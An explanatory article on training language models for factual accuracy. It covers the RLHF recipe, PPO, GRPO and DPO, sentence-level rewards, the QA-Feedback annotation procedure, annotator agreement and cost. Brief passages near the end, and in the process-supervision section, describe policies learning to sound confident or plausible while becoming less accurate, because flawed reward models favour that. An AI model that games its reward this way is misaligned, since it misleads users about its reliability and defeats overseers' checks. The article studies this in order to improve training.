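# Training Language Models for Factual Accuracy with Sentence-Level Feedback and Several Reward Models

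## How models learn from feedback, and why long answers are a problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Ordinarily, each answer gets one score, however long it is. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a finer version for long answers. Annotators mark the sentence or phrase that is wrong and name the kind of fault, a separate reward model is trained for each kind, and the language model receives rewards segment by segment.

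RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now one part of "post-training", the stages that turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. Other stages include training the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Long prose answers rarely come with an answer key, so people, or a model of their preferences, have usually scored them.

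### The standard recipe

The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), into InstructGPT.

The process begins with supervised training. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using a training set of about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model can already answer questions, and later training starts from it. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy.

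Next come the preferences. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse answer. From such pairs they trained a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. For each pair, training minimises the pairwise logistic loss:

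$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the one the labeller rejected, and $r$ the reward model's score. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that the gap between two hidden scores determines the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 3 points, the chance is 95 per cent and the loss falls to 0.05. If it trails by 3 points, the loss is about 3, and training strongly raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

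The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted them so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. The loss also doesn't include the labeller's reasons. If a labeller rejects an answer because of one wrong date in its fourth sentence, the training data record only that the answer lost.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human labels these answers. To keep the policy from wandering off, the researchers subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model:

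$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the current policy, $\pi$, with its probability under the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the term is usually called the "KL penalty". *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why the penalty is needed. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy without the constraint may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers. In InstructGPT the penalty applies at every token, which makes it the only part of the standard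 signal that varies within an answer, but it does not measure whether the answer is true.

### Advantage, and three ways to update a model

A score of 2 is good news if the policy usually gets 1 and bad news if it usually gets 3. Reinforcement learning handles this with the advantage, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write as a difference between two averages:

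$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

For a language model, $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and $a$ is the next token. $V$ is the policy's expected reward when it continues from $s$, and $Q$ is its expected reward when it continues from $s$ with token $a$. Training raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

PPO estimates $V$ with a separate value model, which predicts the final reward from each point in the answer. PPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in a single update, which keeps training stable. The drawback is that PPO needs a second large network, since the value model is typically about as big as the policy.

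*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which removes that network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the paper's experiments). GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in the answer gets this result as its advantage. GRPO also moves the drift penalty from the reward to the loss. According to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), PPO and GRPO are the main current frameworks for reinforcement learning on language models.

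DPO (direct preference optimization), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training. Its derivation starts from the penalised objective above. The policy that maximises that objective can be written down exactly, and turning the formula round expresses the reward through the policy: $\beta$ times the log of the probability ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put into the pairwise loss, the prompt term cancels, since both answers share the prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

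$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step raises the likelihood of the whole preferred answer and lowers that of the whole rejected answer. The step is larger when the policy ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one.

### One false sentence out of five

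Suppose a user asks what the Earth's atmosphere consists of, and the policy writes this invented answer:

Dry air is about 78 per cent nitrogen and about 21 per cent oxygen. The third most common gas is carbon dioxide. The amount of water vapour varies from place to place. Gravity holds the layer of air around the planet.

The third sentence is false, since argon comes third, at a little under 1 per cent. Wu and colleagues use the same error to illustrate their method. The other four sentences are true.

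Suppose the reward model gives this answer a 2, and GRPO compares it with three weaker answers that score 1, 1 and 0. The group average is 1, the standard deviation is about 0.7, and the answer's advantage is about +1.4. Every token receives that advantage, so the update makes "carbon dioxide" more likely along with the correct figures for nitrogen and oxygen. If the other three answers instead score 3, 3 and 4, this answer's score of 2 gives it an advantage of about −1.4, and the update makes its four true sentences less likely along with the false one. The effect of DPO also depends on which answer this one is compared with. If a labeller preferred it to an answer with three errors, training raises the likelihood of the whole text, including the mistake.

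PPO can do better in principle. A perfect value model would predict less reward after the words "carbon dioxide" than before them, and that drop would count against those words even in an answer that scored well. A real value model may miss the drop. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token.

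Whole-answer scoring is therefore noisy, but not necessarily wrong on average. If the reward model reliably notices the error, answers that correctly name argon will score higher than otherwise identical answers that name carbon dioxide. Over many samples, the model becomes less likely to write the false sentence, while the undeserved rewards and penalties for the sentences around it tend to cancel out. Shen and colleagues say that a single score for the whole output credits every step equally, whatever each contributed, and that the resulting estimates have high variance. How much this matters in practice depends on how many samples training can use and how many other things vary between the answers.

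### Two standards for a factual error

Calling the carbon dioxide sentence false assumes a standard, and the experiments in this field use two.

There are two standards for judging factual accuracy. Under the first, an annotator checks the answer against passages supplied with the question. Wu and colleagues use this standard, and their error category covers facts that are "incorrect or unverifiable" based on those passages. Under the second, the answer must be true, even if the evidence for it is outside the passages.

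Checking a sentence against the supplied passages can give a different verdict from checking whether it is true. If the passages mention only nitrogen and oxygen, the sentence "argon comes third" is true but still counts as an error under the passage standard, because nothing there supports it. A false sentence can also pass when a passage is mistaken. Wu and colleagues print a question about when the French joined the American revolution on the colonists' side. One passage supplied with it dates the first secret French shipments to 1775, while another says covert military aid began in the spring of 1776. A passage supports each date, but they can't both be right about when the covert aid began. All three sample answers printed for that question give 1775.

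Ouyang and colleagues measured InstructGPT by both standards. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summarising a text, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. To measure truth about the world, they used TruthfulQA, a public set of test questions. They report in the introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the improvements "small but significant", and one version of the smallest model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ordinary RLHF, with its single score, therefore improved factual accuracy somewhat, though some of the gain may come from the supervised stage, because the comparison is with raw GPT-3. Teaching a model to stay close to its passages may also not help when there are no passages, so a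 result under one standard is weak evidence about the other.

### The case for finer feedback

Wu and colleagues had two complaints about the single score. One is that it gives a sparse signal. In standard RLHF the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with the drift penalty added on top. For an answer of 100 tokens, the reward model contributes 99 zeros and one number. Everything the policy learns about which sentence earned or lost the reward has to come from comparing many such answers, or from the value model's guesses. A reward at the end of every sentence would give the atmosphere answer five numbers, with the negative one next to the mistake.

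Their other complaint is about the labels, and would apply even if the algorithm were perfect. People find it hard to compare two long answers that go wrong in different ways. For example, a second answer to the atmosphere question might correctly name argon but leave out oxygen's share and say twice that gravity holds the air in place. A labeller who cares most about accuracy will choose the second answer, while one who wants a complete and readable answer may well choose the original. Both record only which answer they prefer, and the reward model has to fit both choices with one score per answer. Instructions can settle some of these conflicts, but the InstructGPT project needed different instructions at different stages. It asked labellers to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

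Some evidence suggests that this confusion also affects the reward model. When Wu and colleagues trained one on overall preferences between long answers, it picked the preferred answer in only 57.2 per cent of pairs, where guessing would get 50. Another model, trained with the same loss but only to judge which of two answers left out less information, reached 70.9 per cent. They read the gap as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective to judge than a single kind of fault. That seems plausible, but the 57.2 per cent result does not show how well reward models predict overall preferences in general, because Wu's reward models were small and learned from about 2,800 annotated examples. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and 33,000 training prompts, and their prompts were more varied. In 69.6 per cent of cases, their model correctly predicted the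 overall preferences of labellers whose judgements it had never seen.

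## Two ways feedback can be fine-grained: by location and by criterion

A labeller can give more precise feedback on the atmosphere answer by pointing to the carbon dioxide sentence, or by saying that the problem is accuracy. Wu and colleagues treat location and criterion as separate dimensions, and a training method can use either without the other.

The paper calls location "density", meaning the size of the unit that receives its own reward, which can be part of a sentence, a sentence or the whole answer. It calls the criterion the "error category", meaning one kind of fault, such as irrelevance or factual error. Each of the $K$ criteria has its own reward model. For criterion $k$, a program cuts the answer into $L_k$ segments. The reward model scores each segment, and training attaches the score to the segment's last token. In ordinary RLHF, $K$ and $L_k$ are both 1.

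Feedback density can differ between criteria. In their question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues scored relevance for each sub-sentence, factual accuracy for each sentence, and completeness for the whole answer. They define a reward model's input as the prompt and the entire answer, even when the model scores only one sentence.

### The four combinations

The table applies the four combinations to the atmosphere answer, using invented numbers. Except for the overall score of 2, each score is +1 if the reward model detects no fault and −1 if it detects one.

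| | One criterion | Several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole answer** | Overall quality: 2 | Accuracy: −1; relevance: −1 |
| **Sentence by sentence** | Accuracy: −1 for the carbon dioxide sentence, +1 for each of the others | Carbon dioxide sentence: accuracy −1, relevance +1. Gravity sentence: accuracy +1, relevance −1. Each of the others: +1 and +1 |

The gravity sentence loses a point for relevance because the user asked only what the atmosphere consists of.

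In the bottom right cell, the reward models score falsehood and irrelevance separately, but the policy receives only the sum of their scores. With equal weights, the carbon dioxide sentence and the gravity sentence both get a reward of 0, while a sentence without faults gets 2. The reward still indicates which sentence has a fault, because sentences end at different tokens, but not what kind of fault it is. Separate criteria still let developers decide how much each kind of fault should count.

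Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, used several criteria but did not mark where a fault occurred. Their chatbot, DeepMind's Sparrow, had to follow 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A participant received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether Sparrow had broken it. The researchers used these records to train a single model that takes any of the rules and a dialogue and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule at any point. A separate reward model, trained on people's choices between replies, scored helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the rule scores, put the average and the helpfulness score on a common scale, and added them to programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. The policy received the total at the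 end of its reply.

Separate criteria helped even in this form. When the researchers trained on preferences alone, people preferred Sparrow's replies more often, but it also broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations, and participants who tried to make the finished system break a particular rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. These results are little evidence about factual accuracy, however, because the correctness rules covered such things as false claims to have a body. For ordinary facts, Sparrow relied on web searches, and raters saw the search results beside its replies.

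### Changing density alone: the detoxification experiment

Wu and colleagues also ran an experiment with only one criterion, toxicity, so that they could compare densities. They trained GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 prompts from the web that easily lead GPT-2 to produce offensive text. The scores came from Perspective, an existing classifier that rates text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). In one version of the training, the reward was 1 minus the score of the finished text. In the other, each sentence received the change in toxicity that it caused:

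$$r_j = P(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - P(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

Here $P$ is the Perspective score and $y_j$ is the $j$th sentence. Suppose that the score is 0 before the text begins, 0.10 after its first sentence, 0.60 after an insult in the second, and 0.45 after a mild third sentence. The rewards are −0.10, −0.50 and +0.15. They add up to −0.45, the change in score over the whole text, because the intermediate scores cancel. The whole-text reward would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The two totals differ by 1 for every text, so both schemes rank any two texts in the same order, but the sentence-level scheme puts the largest penalty on the insult. A quirk of the method is that the third sentence earns a positive reward merely by diluting the insult before it.

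For the test, Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each set over all prompts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a larger GPT-2 model assigns the text a high probability. GeDi and DExperts are earlier methods that steer a model's word choices during generation.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
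|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, without this training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence rewards | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Sentence-level rewards cut toxicity by 58 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the whole-text reward, and fluency barely declined. Toxicity also fell in fewer training steps, although each text required more calls to the classifier.

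The two versions differed in the strength of their drift penalty as well as in density. Wu and colleagues tuned each version separately and chose settings that gave similar perplexity, which left the whole-text version with a penalty three times as strong. They found that a stronger penalty leaves more toxicity in the text, so the penalty may explain some of the gap in toxicity. It can't easily explain the whole result, because a stronger penalty should also have made the whole-text version more fluent, and that version was less fluent.

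The experiment is good evidence that a policy learns faster from a well-placed reward, but it leaves open whether anyone can place rewards for factual accuracy equally well. This is mainly because a program can often detect an insult from the words alone, but needs evidence to detect a false date. The result is also harder to apply to factual accuracy because the texts were at most 48 tokens long, which left few sentences to divide the credit among, and because the same classifier produced both the rewards and the test scores.

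### Redistributed scores, reasoning steps and written critiques

The sentence rewards in the detoxification experiment came from dividing up an existing classifier's score, without any new human judgement. Other researchers have done the same with ordinary preference reward models. *RED* (2024) uses the reward model's running score to give each token a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to the original score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the calculation in the model's last layer. They prove that the best policy under the redistributed reward is also the best under the original, and they report faster and more stable training.

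Redistributing a reward model's score across tokens can't reveal a fault that the model missed, and the attention method can reward a fault even when the model detected it. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. If the atmosphere answer scores 2 and 30 per cent of the attention falls on "carbon dioxide", the false words receive +0.6. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, warns against treating different quantities as one thing called "credit". A token's influence on a score is one such quantity, and it doesn't measure whether the sentence containing the token is true. Fully fine-grained feedback requires a person or program to judge the sentence itself.

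Process supervision gives feedback by location for reasoning. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines it as a reward for each step, and outcome supervision as a single total reward for the whole sequence. It counts preferences between whole answers as outcome supervision. By these definitions, fine-grained RLHF is process supervision with sentences as its steps. However, a step in a mathematical solution serves to reach a final answer, which a program can often check, while a sentence in an explanation is itself part of what the reader wants.

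This difference affects how far results from mathematics carry over. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that process-based and outcome-based supervision led to similar numbers of wrong final answers on school mathematics problems. But among solutions with the right final answer, at least 12.4 per cent contained a wrong step when the researchers trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8 per cent for their best process-based method. Errors in the steps are the relevant measure for factual prose, because no final answer makes up for them. Even without separate labels for each step, training against a reward model that had learned only from final answers lowered the share of these solutions with a wrong step to 5.5 per cent.

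*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step-level feedback on harder problems. OpenAI's labellers marked 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on these labels then chose among solutions written by another model, and picked a correct one for 78.2 per cent of test problems. The researchers deliberately did not use the reward model for reinforcement learning, so their result shows that step labels produce a better reward model, but not how much a policy would learn from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of a risk that also applies to prose. If a step-level reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

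Written critiques can contain more information than either kind of score. For example, "Argon comes third, not carbon dioxide" gives the location of the error, its kind and the correction. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, though, so it can't use a critique directly. Wu and colleagues describe work in which a second model uses the critique to rewrite the answer, a reward model picks the best rewrite, and the language model learns to imitate it. Other systems store critiques and retrieve them when a new question comes in.

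### Hard cases

Some faults have no clear location, and some fall under more than one criterion. In "Nitrogen is the most common gas, and carbon dioxide is the third", a sentence-level penalty for the false second clause also counts against the true first one. Such mixtures are common. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) broke biographies written by ChatGPT into single facts and found an average of 4.4 per sentence. In 40 per cent of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some facts but not others. Splitting sentences at commas and semicolons, as Wu and colleagues do, would separate the two clauses in the example above. It would not separate the claims in "Nitrogen and carbon dioxide are the first and third most common gases", because they share most of their words. A checker can restate them as two claims, but must then decide which tokens to penalize for the false one.

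Omissions have no location in an answer, so if it never mentions argon, no span in it is at fault. Wu and colleagues therefore score completeness once for the whole answer, though their annotators mark the sentence in the supplied passages that contains the missing information. The criterion thus limits how dense the feedback can be. Identifying false sentences, however precisely, also won't make an answer complete. Min and colleagues point out that their measure, the share of an answer's facts that have support, can favour a model that writes less. An answer consisting only of "Dry air is about 78 per cent nitrogen" would get a perfect score.

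Sentences that are each true can be misleading together. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked language models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the year an American football figure died. Wikipedia supports every fact in the model's paragraph, so it scores 100 per cent on the measure of Min and colleagues, even though the man it describes never existed. Chiang and Lee propose grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about one person and checking the whole group against that person's page. This lowered scores by 8 to 16 per cent for models that mixed people up.

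A reward model for single sentences could catch such errors if it took the whole answer into account, but it would still have to decide which sentence to penalise. Wu and colleagues' illustration of their method shows this difficulty, using the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sample answer says that it takes longer, which earns −0.5 for factual accuracy. It then says, "The reason is that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes," which earns +0.5. The second sentence is right about the temperature but wrong to give it as the reason for something false.

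An error can also produce further errors. Suppose that the atmosphere answer went on to say "Argon comes fourth." This is false, but it follows from the claim about carbon dioxide, and researchers have treated such cases differently:

- Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake and labelled every step from that point on as incorrect.
- Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step.
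- Min and colleagues had a label, "irrelevant", that covered facts depending on an earlier unsupported one. These facts lower an answer's score just as unsupported facts do.
- Wu and colleagues had annotators check each statement against the passages, so the argon sentence would be a second factual error. If a later sentence merely repeated the claim about carbon dioxide, they would label it as repetition, because each span gets only one label and repetition takes priority over factual error.

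The rule that Uesato and colleagues used makes sense for mathematics, where one wrong step usually invalidates everything built on it. In the atmosphere answer, it would also mark the sentence on water vapour as wrong, though that sentence is true whatever comes before it. Checking each sentence separately avoids this but penalises one misconception several times. That seems acceptable in training, since the reader has been misled more than once. The extra penalties also count against the sentence that began the error, because a token's advantage takes later rewards into account.

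## Collecting the labels: procedure, agreement and cost

Wu and colleagues collected their fine-grained labels in a dataset called QA-Feedback, which they released in June 2023. Its questions come from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions with long human-written answers, averaging about 65 words. One question is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" It has two correct answers, because Arthur Meighen replaced Robert Borden in July of that year, and a good reply explains this.

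ASQA normally requires a system to search Wikipedia for evidence, but Wu and colleagues removed that step. They matched the evidence snippets that come with each question to full Wikipedia passages, and gave the model those passages along with the question. They first trained the model, T5-large, on 1,000 of the human-written answers. It then wrote one answer to each of another 3,353 questions, and people marked the faults in those answers.

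### What an annotator does

The annotators worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the question, the passages, ASQA's human-written answer and the model's answer. The worker highlighted every error in the model's answer, keeping each span as short as possible and limiting it to one piece of information, and then chose one of five labels. If several labels fitted, the worker used the one that comes first in this table:

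| Label | When it applies | What the worker adds | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The span is neither an answer nor useful background | | C1 |
| Repetitive | The span repeats earlier text | The earlier text | C1 |
| Inconsistent fact | The span conflicts with the passages | The passage sentence that it conflicts with | C2 |
| Unverifiable fact | No passage mentions it, and it isn't common sense | | C2 |
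| Incoherent | The span has a serious grammatical error, makes no sense or doesn't fit its context | | C1 |

Wu and colleagues later merged the five labels into two criteria. C2 covers the faults that a worker can detect only by reading the passages, and C1 covers the rest.

The worker then looked for omissions, the third criterion (C3). For each one, the worker marked the passage sentence containing the missing information and classified that information as part of the answer itself, major background or minor background. Finally, the worker corrected the model's answer, changing as little as possible.

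Suppose a worker receives the atmosphere answer, with passages that list nitrogen, oxygen and argon in that order. The worker highlights "carbon dioxide" as an inconsistent fact and cites the passage sentence about argon. That sentence also contains a missing answer, so one mistake produces a C2 label and a C3 label. The remark about gravity counts as irrelevant if the human-written answer leaves it out. The corrected version names argon and omits the remark about gravity.

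The human-written answer matters because the instructions count background as useful only if that answer uses it and the passages contain it. Wu and colleagues say that collecting such feedback in practice should not require a human-written answer. They showed one to the workers so that the workers would interpret each question as ASQA's writers had, which made the comparison with models trained on ASQA's answers fair. Their claim is convincing for factual errors, since workers had to judge those strictly from the passages. For irrelevance and omissions, a project without human-written answers would need a different definition of what belongs in an answer.

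### False statements that count as irrelevant

Of the error spans that workers marked, 76 per cent were C1 and 24 per cent were C2. These figures make factual errors look rarer than they were, because workers checked a span's facts only if it was neither irrelevant nor repetitive. (Incoherence comes last in the order of priority, but it made up only about 1 per cent of errors.)

The rule saves time because an irrelevant remark should be removed whether or not it is true, so checking it against several passages would not change the correction. However, a span that is both irrelevant and false is recorded only as irrelevant. Suppose that workers mark 100 spans, 76 as C1 and 24 as C2, and that a quarter of the C1 spans also contain a false statement. Then 24 + 19 = 43 spans contain a factual error, nearly twice the recorded number. The real figure is unknown because workers did not check C1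 spans for factual errors. For the same reason, Wu and colleagues left sentences with only a C1 label out of the training data for their factual reward model.

Workers also found information missing from 75 per cent of the answers. Of the passage sentences they marked as missing, 31 per cent contained part of the answer itself, and the rest contained background.

### How far annotators agreed

Wu and colleagues measured agreement by having two workers mark each of 300 answers. The workers seldom chose exactly the same spans. For the same mistake, one might highlight "carbon dioxide" and the other the whole sentence. They agreed much more often on whether a larger unit contained an error: 83 per cent of sub-sentences for C1, 92 per cent of sentences for C2, and 85 per cent of whole answers for C3. The researchers chose the density of each reward accordingly, and factual accuracy gets one reward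 per sentence partly because people could agree at that level.

A figure of 92 per cent sounds close to perfect, but two people who mostly answer "no error" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Suppose each annotator flags 20 per cent of sentences. By chance, both would flag the same sentence 4 per cent of the time and both would pass it 64 per cent of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.68 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75.

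The same example looks less impressive in whole numbers. Out of 100 sentences, each annotator flags 20, and they share 16 of these, so they disagree on 8. If one annotator flags a sentence, there is an 80 per cent chance that the other does too.

The 20 per cent is hypothetical, but the training set gives some idea of the real rates. It contains 1,600 sentences with a C2 error and 3,411 without any error. Sentences with a C2 error make up 32 per cent of these, but a smaller share of all sentences, because the count leaves out those with only a C1 error. For C1, the training set has 7,379 flagged sub-sentences and 8,059 clean ones. The table estimates kappa from these rates, assuming that both annotators flag equally often and that the 300 answers resemble the rest.

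| Criterion | Observed agreement | Share flagged | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, per sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 50% | 0.66 |
| C2, per sentence | 92% | 20% (hypothetical) | 68% | 0.75 |
| C2, per sentence | 92% | 32% | 57% | 0.82 |
| C3, per answer | 85% | 75% | 63% | 0.60 |

Factual accuracy still ranks first, but completeness drops from second place to last. The result for factual accuracy also depends on errors being fairly common. If each annotator flagged only 5 per cent of sentences, 92 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.16. For newer models that make fewer mistakes, the same raw agreement would therefore be much weaker evidence that the labels are reliable.

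*On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, even though its annotators compared each summary with its source document. Three Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test marked each of 100 summaries. Their agreement on whether a summary contained any factual error was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. It was 0.56 for errors that added something the document didn't contain, but only 0.19 for errors that distorted its content. QA-Feedback avoids part of this difficulty by merging "inconsistent" and "unverifiable" into one criterion, so workers who disagree about which of the two applies still produce the same training label.

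### What six minutes buys

Wu and colleagues say fine-grained feedback costs no more than preferences. In their project, both kinds of feedback took a worker about 6 minutes per question and paid about $1.65, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, marking 3,353 answers takes about 335 hours and costs about $5,500 in pay.

A worker on the fine-grained task marked only one answer, however, whereas a worker on the preference task read four answers to the same question and compared every pair, which gave six preferences. Marking an answer therefore cost $1.65, while each preference cost about 28 cents. After dropping ties, the researchers had about 15,000 preference pairs for training, compared with about 2,800 marked answers.

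Six consistent preferences only rank four answers, whereas each marked answer came with verdicts on about five sub-sentences and on the facts in its sentences, a list of omissions and a corrected version. The larger number of preferences is therefore not necessarily better value for money. Equal spending on the two kinds of label also makes the later comparison between the two training methods fair in one important respect. But the figures don't show that a person can mark an answer as quickly as they can compare it with another.

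The six minutes also exclude the work of selecting and supervising the workers. The researchers designed a five-question qualification test, reviewed about 70 submissions by hand and kept 15 workers. They then monitored the labels throughout the project and sent the workers comments. The same 15 people gave the preferences, so this work benefited both kinds of feedback, but a project that hires without such a test can't count on the same agreement.

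ASQA already included the evidence and human-written answers. Each answer takes about 15 minutes to write, so a project without them would spend about 21 minutes per question instead of 6. The error categories also took work to develop, and they suit short factual answers based on passages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks may need different categories and feedback densities, and that defining them takes considerable manual effort.

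### Marking likes and dislikes

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, December 2025) gives a cleaner comparison of annotation time, because its annotators read two answers whether or not they marked spans. The annotators judged long answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Each answer drew on one document, such as a restaurant review, a news article or a research paper. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in both answers, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. This took 455 seconds per pair on average, compared with 419 seconds for choosing the better answer alone.

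The difference of 36 seconds is surprisingly small, given that annotators made about five highlights per answer and ticked nearly four reasons for each, or some forty ticks per pair. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two long answers already requires most of the same thinking. The highlights were also long, averaging about 80 words by the paper's totals, and annotators were told only to "briefly skim" the source document. The study therefore shows that people can record their opinions of a passage in little extra time, but checking its facts is a different and slower task.

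Annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better (kappa 0.47), but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because nobody had asked the annotators to mark everything, and one person might endorse another's highlights. They treat the variety as information about what different people want. That is reasonable for tone or depth but works less well for factual errors, because if two people check the same sentence against the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong.

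The researchers gave the highlights and reasons to the same Llama model, which rewrote the disliked spans one at a time from left to right. Each step produced a pair of answers, with the newer version treated as the better one. The researchers trained a copy of the model on these pairs with a method related to DPO, and did not train reward models on the highlights. For comparison, they trained another copy on the annotators' choices between the original answers.

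Four people then judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new prompts. The model trained on stepwise rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on ordinary preferences. Elo is a rating system from chess, and on its usual scale a gap of 169 points means the higher-rated model wins about 73 per cent of the time. The estimate is imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

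The stepwise method's larger training set could explain some of the improvement, since it had 1,303 pairs and the preference method had 277. But cutting the stepwise pairs to 277 lowered the rating only to 1620, and pairing the original answer with its final rewrite gave 1612. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from a targeted rewrite, and breaking it into steps seems to add little. The judges assessed general quality, and a factual error was only one of 19 listed reasons for disliking a span, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model became more accurate.

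### Spotting errors without supplied evidence

Labels can be wrong even when annotators agree strongly, because two people may miss the same mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how many factual errors paid workers find without being given the evidence. Workers from Prolific, another online marketplace, checked news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers for seven kinds of fault. Their instructions for checking factual accuracy were to use Wikipedia or Google.

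The researchers also varied the model's tone, using a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They then checked a sample of answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found at least one factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone of the answers | Errors found by workers | Errors found by the researchers |
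|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In answers written with no instruction about tone, the workers reported errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. In authoritative answers, they reported them less than a tenth as often. The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders, with workers finding the authoritative answers most accurate and researchers finding them least accurate. A reward model trained on the workers' labels could therefore make a policy sound confident while its accuracy got worse.

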